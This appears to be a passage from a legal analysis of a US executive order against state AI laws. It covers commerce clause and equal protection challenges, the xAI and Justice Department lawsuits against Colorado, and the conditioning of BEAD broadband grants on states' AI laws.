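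Their extraterritoriality argument starts from the laws' reach beyond state borders. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, applied to any model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Under that wording, a developer in Texas with no New York customers could be liable because another company built a New York service on its model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas raises a similar objection to RAISE and Colorado's 2024 act in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025). R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues more cautiously that AI involves interstate commerce far more than older technologies did, so some state laws may violate the Commerce Clause.

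Some of the examples are weaker than they look. Perault and Ramaswamy say that Colorado's 2024 act had no provision limiting it to conduct or sales in the state, but the act defined developers and deployers as those "doing business in this state". SB 53 and RAISE also mostly don't apply to small companies. The argument about small firms is stronger against AB 2013, which has no revenue threshold, but that law requires only a summary of training data.

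Bullock's main reply is that the claim about benefits is a policy judgment. New York's legislature thought that safety protocols would protect the public and Andreessen Horowitz disagrees, but *Pike* does not require a judge to choose between them. Bullock quotes Gorsuch's statement in *Ross* that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". In a later paper, *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) themselves argue that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state AI law's costs and benefits well. They present this as a flaw in how courts apply the doctrine, but in a lawsuit the lack of data would usually help the state, because the challenger has to prove that the burden is excessive.

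### Whether companies can comply state by state

The Harvard Law Review essay disputes the idea that digital products must be the same everywhere. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court in New York struck down a state law on sexual material online, largely because publishers could not tell which visitors were in New York, so complying meant changing what everyone saw. The essay argues that geolocation and identity checks have solved that problem. It cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages and noted how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. But *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so it supports the commerce clause argument only indirectly.

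The essay's argument is persuasive when applied to what users see. A company can show Coloradans a notice that an automated system helped decide their loan application without showing it to Kansans, and it can switch off a chatbot feature in one state. The argument does not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't control where people use them, and users in New York could easily evade a ban in the license.

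Geolocation also does little to keep duties about model development within one state. SB 53 and RAISE apply to models that a developer trains once and sells across the country, and no developer would build a separate California version to avoid a reporting rule. Perault and Ramaswamy are right that a state can influence national practice through such duties.

That does not make the burden excessive, though. A developer can publish a safety framework for California without changing what it offers in Texas, and can reuse much of it for New York. The cost is mostly paperwork and staff time, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The version of RAISE that Perault and Ramaswamy criticized also required safeguards against "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which could have changed the model itself. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought the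 act closer to SB 53.

A state would have a much harder time defending its AI law if the law conflicted with another state's. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so truckers had to change equipment or avoid one of the states. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. An AI equivalent would be a California law requiring developers to remove certain virology papers from training data and a Texas law forbidding them to remove any lawful research. A single model could not satisfy both laws, and training a second one would be extremely expensive. SB 53 and RAISE do not put developers in that position.

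A ruling broad enough to invalidate them would also reach laws in Republican states. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, and applies the ban to companies that do business there. It also limits how large social media platforms moderate posts, and companies would find it costly to moderate separately for each state. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* accepts that the principle applies to Republican states too, naming Texas and Florida alongside California and New York as states that could end up setting national rules. Republican attorneys general would have good reason to oppose such a ruling.

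### The Justice Department's equal protection claim

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put the commerce clause argument before a court on 9 April 2026, when it sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the 2024 act. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarizes the claim. xAI said the act covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the company built or ran it, and might force developers to retrain models nationwide for speculative local benefits. The company also argued that the act compelled speech, was too vague and violated the Equal Protection Clause.

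The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing only that the act violates equal protection. The order's first listed ground for challenging state AI laws is that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. But the Department's complaint does not mention the act's interstate effects, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) note in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

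The likely reason is procedural. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2000h-2, part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal government may join a lawsuit over a denial of equal protection based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. xAI had pleaded such a claim, and the Acting Attorney General certified the case. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico held that the statute gave the government an unconditional right to intervene and granted its motion the same day, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Colorado did not oppose the motion.

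In its first count, the Department alleges that Colorado compelled discrimination. The act covered disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice affects one group worse than another. A company that found a gap between groups in its model's results would fear liability and adjust the model until the gap closed. The Department argues that where places are limited, as in hiring, this adjustment means rejecting some people because of their race or sex.

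Its best precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against those who passed. It relied on the federal employment statute and left the constitutional question open, but its reasoning suggests that fear of liability alone does not excuse a decision based on race.

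Colorado could answer that its act required reasonable care to protect against "unlawful" impact, not equal outcomes. Many ways of reducing bias, such as removing postal codes from a lending model, also treat everyone identically. Adding points for applicants of a particular race would treat people differently, but nothing in the act called for that.

The Department's theory would also endanger federal civil rights law. Employers have faced disparate impact liability under the Civil Rights Act since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted similar liability in housing, while warning that racial quotas would raise serious constitutional questions. Under that approach, Colorado could ask companies to look for unjustified disparities but could not push them into using quotas. Because the Department challenged Colorado's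 whole act before any enforcement, it could not rely on the worst possible application.

The second count concerns the act's exemption for AI used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The act did not treat this use as algorithmic discrimination, and the Department says that Colorado thereby authorized intentional discrimination. In *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a California constitutional amendment that protected property owners' freedom to discriminate, because it involved the state in private discrimination.

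This count has more support in the act's text, since the exemption openly favors certain purposes. But an employer can expand a pool by advertising a job more widely, without preferring anyone when it decides whom to hire. The exemption also left other discrimination laws in force, unlike the California amendment, which overrode them. If the Department won, a court could strike only the exemption, leaving xAI with more duties than before.

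### What happened after Colorado changed its law

No court has ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the 2024 act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. Weiser also may not later pursue violations from that period. xAI must file the motion, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order's wording does not limit the protection to xAI.

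Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks later, so the order also covers it. The new act can take effect in January 2027 while Weiser remains barred from enforcing it. Colorado published proposed rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). By 16 November, the docket showed no injunction motion or amended complaint.

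EPIC says that the new act may make some or all of the claims moot. The equal protection claim is the most likely to be moot, because Colorado repealed both the duty that the Department attacked and the definition that contained the diversity exemption. To continue, the Department would have to argue that applying Colorado's ordinary discrimination law to AI is unconstitutional, which is a far more ambitious claim. The commerce clause claim would also be weaker against the new act, because varying notices by state is easier than retraining a model. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* nevertheless predicts that both xAI and the Department will challenge the new act.

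### xAI's suits in California and Minnesota

xAI sued over AB 2013, California's training data law, in December 2025. A federal judge refused to block the law on 5 March 2026, criticizing the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute has filed a brief supporting a lenient First Amendment test for such disclosure laws.

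In July 2026 xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in images, on First Amendment grounds. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest arguing that the ban went further than federal law, but it took no side on xAI's request for an injunction (Constantin, 2026, *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*). The judge denied the injunction on 4 September because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day.

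### Whether the federal government can sue alone

Private companies brought all three cases. If the Task Force filed its own commerce clause suit, it would first have to show standing, which requires a concrete injury that the state law caused and a court could remedy. Complying with an AI law costs a developer money, but the harm to the federal government is less obvious.

A recent decision on California's egg standards shows the difficulty. The Justice Department had sued the state, arguing that a federal egg inspection statute preempted the standards. Daily Intake's *District Court Rules That DOJ Has No Standing* (2026) reports that the court rejected the claim that a preempted state law injures the federal government merely by existing. The court reasoned that preemption gives private parties a right to engage in certain conduct free of conflicting state rules.

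The same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a commerce clause suit, because the government could not even point to a federal statute that the state had contradicted. In *Dennis v. Higgins* (1991), the Supreme Court described protection from unconstitutional burdens on commerce as a right that individuals can enforce, which suggests that a developer is the natural plaintiff.

The federal government would probably rely on *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let it obtain an injunction against a railroad strike that was obstructing interstate commerce and the mail. It could also cite *Arizona v. United States* (2012), where the Court decided a federal challenge to a state immigration law without questioning the government's standing to sue. Both cases show that the government can sometimes sue to protect national interests, but *Debs* involved trains that had physically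 stopped, and *Arizona* involved detailed federal immigration statutes.

In *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, law professor Bernard Bell argues for a different barrier. Bell says courts should refuse to hear commerce clause suits by the executive branch against non-discriminatory state laws, because the Constitution leaves it to Congress to decide when state rules burden the national market too much. Otherwise, a President who could not persuade Congress to preempt those laws could ask judges to do it. Bell would still let companies sue, but acknowledges that this exception is awkward because courts normally refuse to decide such political questions no matter who raises them. It is hard to see how judges could weigh a law's burdens against its benefits in a suit by a company such as xAI if they cannot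 do so when the government sues.

The Department can avoid much of this problem when a company sues first. It can file a statement of interest, as it did in Minnesota, without becoming a party. But the Civil Rights Act gives it a right to join only cases with an equal protection claim, and a lawsuit against SB 53's reporting duties probably wouldn't include one.

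## Withholding federal money from states with AI laws

A state that wins every lawsuit over its AI law might still repeal it to keep federal money. Section 5 of the order relies on that pressure, and Bullock thinks it could affect state AI legislation more than any other provision. Its main target is the non-deployment funds of BEAD, a program run by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). An official confirmed in September 2026 that $21 billion of the program's budget would remain after the planned construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

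Congress could probably require states to give up some AI laws in return for broadband money. The executive branch is much less likely to have the power to add that condition when Congress did not.

### What Congress could demand

The Spending Clause lets Congress use grants to get states to do things it could not order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of federal highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court set out five limits on conditions on federal grants. The spending must serve the general welfare, and Congress must state the condition clearly. The condition must also relate to the federal interest in the program, must not require anything unconstitutional, and must not be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion".

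Courts defer to Congress on what serves the general welfare, and repealing an AI law would not normally violate anyone's constitutional rights. The dispute over BEAD is therefore about whether the funding condition is clear, whether it is related to the program's purpose, and whether it coerces states.

The rule that Congress must state the conditions of federal grants clearly comes from *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981). Residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities sued under a federal funding law that declared a right to "appropriate treatment" in the least restrictive setting. The Court held that the state did not owe them this, because Congress had not clearly made it a condition of the money. It reasoned that a grant works much like a contract, so a state must be able to tell what terms it is accepting.

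Congress could meet this requirement by writing the AI condition into a statute, and in 2025 it considered doing so. The final drafts of the moratorium on state AI laws offered states a share of $500 million in new BEAD money. According to Bullock, a state that regulated AI would have risked its existing BEAD funds only if it had taken the new money. The Senate removed the moratorium, and the BEAD statute still does not mention AI.

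Relatedness is harder to judge. In *Dole*, different drinking ages gave young people a reason to drive across state lines to drink, which made federally funded roads more dangerous. The link between AI laws and broadband is weaker. California's SB 53, for example, does not make it harder to lay cable in a rural county. Still, courts have rarely enforced this limit strictly, and a clear statement from Congress that AI rules reduce the value of new networks might satisfy it.

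### How much pressure is too much

*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) is the only case in which the Supreme Court has found a grant condition coercive. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health program for low-income people, and a state that refused the expansion could lose all its existing Medicaid money. That was more than 10% of an average state's total budget. Seven justices held that states had no real choice. In *Dole*, South Dakota stood to lose less than 0.5% of its budget.

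BEAD falls between the two. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, calculates that West Virginia's non-deployment money, roughly $570 million, equals about 2.8% of the state's $20.4 billion budget. Even the most exposed states would lose only 2% to 3% of a year's spending. They would also lose it only once, whereas Medicaid money arrives every year. Spread over four years, West Virginia's loss would be about 0.7% of its annual budget.

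States can respond by citing *NFIB*, where Chief Justice Roberts objected partly because Congress was threatening to withhold money for an existing program to make states join what was in effect a new one. The federal government allocated BEAD money to states in June 2023, more than two years before the order, and AI regulation is a separate subject. Bullock considers the plan "arguably" coercive. McGrail thinks coercion is unlikely to be a problem for the administration, and the figures support that view, because the Court has never found a loss of 3% coercive. An offer that a state can realistically refuse is not coercive, even if refusing is expensive.

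### How the BEAD statute distributes money

The executive branch has no spending power of its own. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Trump's 2017 order on sanctuary cities because Congress had not authorized the administration to withhold the grants. To condition broadband grants on states' AI laws, the administration therefore needs to find authority in 47 U.S.C. § 1702, *Grants for broadband deployment*.

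Subsection (c) divides the money by a formula that does not depend on a state's other laws. Each state gets at least $100 million, and 10% of the program's budget goes to states according to their share of unserved locations in high-cost areas. NTIA must divide the rest according to each state's share of all unserved locations, which are homes and businesses without reliable service of at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads.

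A state must then submit an initial and a final plan for spending its allocation. Under subsection (e), NTIA decides whether "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest, serves the purposes of the act and fits the uses listed in subsection (f). Those uses include building networks, mapping, connecting institutions such as schools and libraries, and helping people get online. The last is any use that NTIA finds necessary "to facilitate the goals of the Program". If a state does not use its full allocation by the deadline, NTIA must redistribute the rest to other states under the formula.

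The non-deployment funds exist because NTIA changed the program in June 2025. It dropped the preference for fiber-optic cable, made states hold new rounds of bidding and withdrew its approval for uses such as digital skills classes. Cheaper construction plans then left states with large unspent allocations.

### The administration's theory and McGrail's reply

The order cites subsections (e) and (f) as authority for the AI condition. It directs Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects and "the growth of AI applications reliant on high-speed networks". As McGrail reconstructs the argument, AI applications increase demand for fast connections, so state laws that hold back AI make federally funded networks less valuable. On that reasoning, NTIA could conclude that giving more money to a state with such laws is not in the public interest.

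McGrail replies that subsection (e) directs NTIA to judge the proposed use of the money. Suppose California asks to spend $50 million on teaching older people to use the internet. The classes would cost the same and help the same people whether or not SB 53 was in force. On McGrail's reading, NTIA could reject the plan because the classes were wasteful, but not because of SB 53, which doesn't affect how California would use the money.

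Congress's allocation formula supports the same reading. If NTIA could disqualify a state over any policy it disliked, it could replace Congress's allocation with its own. McGrail adds that the administration's theory has no clear limit, since NTIA could also argue that blockchain applications need fast connections and deny money to states that restrict cryptocurrency.

The administration's best textual argument rests on the last item in subsection (f), which lets states spend money on unlisted uses only if NTIA finds them necessary. Some non-deployment uses, such as workforce training, are not listed by name and so need that finding. NTIA could probably refuse to fund workforce training in every state. But that power, too, concerns how money is used, and it would be odd to find training necessary in Texas and unnecessary in California because of California's AI laws. NTIA also has less discretion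 over mapping and programs to help people get online, which Congress listed by name.

States can also argue that under the rule on final plans, once NTIA approves a state's plan, it "shall make available" the remainder of the state's allocation. By the end of August 2026, NTIA had approved every final plan, although California's and Illinois's still needed clearance from another Commerce agency, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The government could respond that those plans covered only construction, so states have no approved use for the remaining money. That response is somewhat unfair to states whose other uses NTIA had approved and then cancelled.

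McGrail argues that if a court found the text ambiguous, the major questions doctrine and the *Pennhurst* rule would both favor the states. The administration could object that the major questions doctrine concerns regulation, not grants, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar distinction in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), when it applied the doctrine to the cancellation of student loans.

### Why states could lose anyway

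Congress made NTIA's decisions on BEAD unusually hard to challenge. States normally sue over grant conditions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. Subsection (o) exempts BEAD decisions from that act. Subsection (n) sends challenges to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must uphold NTIA's decision unless there was corruption, fraud, partiality or similar misconduct, which does not include an honest misreading of the statute.

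A state could argue that a decision beyond NTIA's powers is not a decision "under this section", so subsection (n) does not apply. Courts sometimes hear such claims, but in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court described this kind of review as very narrow. It is generally available only when an agency has violated a specific prohibition in a statute. The BEAD statute sets a mandatory formula but does not expressly forbid NTIA to consider state AI laws.

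A constitutional claim is a better option for a state, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring one. The state could argue under *Pennhurst* that Congress never gave notice of an AI condition. The government would point out that this is nearly the same as arguing that the statute does not authorize one. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. If a judge treated the *Pennhurst* claim as statutory, the state could lose without a ruling on whether NTIA had read the statute correctly.

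Bullock gives states "at least a decent chance". Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff who advises investors, saw a "material chance" that the states could overturn the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

Congress may get a chance to object before any court rules. GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, concluded that NTIA's June 2025 changes were a rule and that NTIA should have submitted them to Congress before they took effect. Route Fifty's *BEAD changes broke the law, federal watchdog finds* (2026) quotes GAO's reasoning that the changes "substantially affect the rights or obligations" of participants outside the agency. A notice disqualifying states over AI laws would do the same, so NTIA would probably have to submit it too. Congress could then vote to cancel the notice, though Trump could veto the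 resolution. The statute that requires submission also restricts lawsuits over an agency's failure to comply, so it would not help states much in court.

### Other federal grants

Section 5(b) extends the idea to discretionary grants across the federal government, which gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year. Bullock estimates that more than a quarter of that money is discretionary, meaning that agencies have some choice over who receives it.

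How much choice an agency has depends on the statute that authorizes each grant. If Congress told an agency to support the adoption of AI in public services, the agency could plausibly prefer states that restrict such uses less. But an agency that funds flood defenses would struggle to explain why a state's AI law matters. Bullock expects that agencies can't withhold most discretionary grants over state AI laws, but thinks they may be able to withhold a few for almost any reason.

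A dispute over immigration shows how courts might treat such conditions. After Trump ordered agencies to keep federal money from sanctuary jurisdictions, the Department of Transportation required all its grant recipients to cooperate with immigration enforcement. A group of states sued, and in November 2025 the federal district court in Rhode Island ruled for them. It held that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the Spending Clause.

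A state could make all three arguments against an AI condition on an ordinary transport or education grant. Against a BEAD condition, subsection (o) rules out the second argument and subsection (n) makes the first harder to make. The ruling also has limited value as precedent, because a district court's decision does not bind other courts. Bullock noted in December 2025 that higher courts might still reverse the ruling.

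In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court indicated that lawsuits demanding payment of terminated grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and rarely issues injunctions. So a state would do better to challenge an AI condition before an agency cancels its grant.

### A promise not to enforce a law

Under section 5(b), agencies must consider offering states with conflicting AI laws a "binding agreement" not to enforce those laws while they receive the grant. States could object that this violates the anti-commandeering rule, which stops the federal government from ordering states to enact, repeal or administer laws.

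The Supreme Court developed the rule in three main cases. In *New York v. United States* (1992), it struck down a law that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on people buying handguns. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) is closest to the AI dispute. Congress had barred states from authorizing sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to repeal its ban. The Court ruled for New Jersey, holding that Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law or forbid it from passing one.

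Under these cases, even Congress could not order Colorado to stop enforcing its AI act. Congress can preempt state law, but *Murphy* requires it to do so by regulating private parties, for instance by giving AI developers a right to operate under a single federal standard.

An offer of money is different because the state can refuse it. In *New York*, the Court upheld another part of the same waste law, which paid states that met federal deadlines. If an agency offers Colorado $5 million for a three-year project if the state suspends its AI act for that time, Colorado can turn down the money and keep enforcing the act. The anti-commandeering rule does not forbid such a deal if Congress has authorized the condition.

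The answer changes if the offer is coercive or unauthorized. One grant of $5 million would not put much pressure on a state, but section 5(b) covers every agency. If dozens of agencies attached the same condition to their grants, a state's combined loss might come much closer to the 10% in *NFIB*. That case concerned a single program, so it is unclear whether a court would add the losses together. Lack of authority is the more likely problem, since each agency's own grant statute would have to authorize it to demand such a promise.

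The agreement could also be hard to carry out. A state transport department that signs a grant contract may have no power to suspend an act of the legislature, particularly if an independently elected attorney general enforces it. If the act lets individuals sue, the state's promise might not stop them.

### What Commerce has published

The order gave Commerce until 11 March 2026 to publish both its evaluation of "onerous" state AI laws and the notice on BEAD. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that Commerce had not completed or publicly announced either document. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, said on 22 June that both were still missing. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* wrongly states that the evaluation appeared on 11 March and listed laws including Colorado's 2024 act and SB 53.

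NTIA has postponed its guidance repeatedly. Its head, Arielle Roth, announced the first delay on 6 March, citing the volume of comments, and told a House subcommittee in June that the guidance would come "this summer". On 3 September, NTIA published a notice that only set up another round of construction for locations that earlier bidding had missed. NTIA left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", in which it would also have to identify the states that lose access because of their AI laws.

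That could take a long time. An NTIA spokesperson said the agency first wanted a better idea of what the new round would cost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The round's deadlines total 277 days and would run until June 2027. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave NTIA roughly $12 billion to $15 billion to withhold or release.

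Members of both parties want the money released. In a June letter, four House Democrats called the delay itself unlawful and described the money as "state allocations—not discretionary federal reserves" (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026). Six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, then pressed Commerce for the guidance in a letter reported on 30 September (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). No guidance naming ineligible states had appeared by early December.

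The threat probably works best on the administration's allies. Bullock quotes two conservative commentators who observed during the 2025 moratorium debate that small, rural, conservative states need BEAD money, while California and New York can do without it. Refusing the money would still cost California $1.4 billion, which advocacy groups urged the state to turn down because they feared that the conditions would preempt other state regulations, according to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*.

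A court would probably dismiss as premature a lawsuit over the AI condition filed before NTIA disqualifies a state. Until then, a legislature considering an AI bill has to guess whether the bill will cost the state broadband money.
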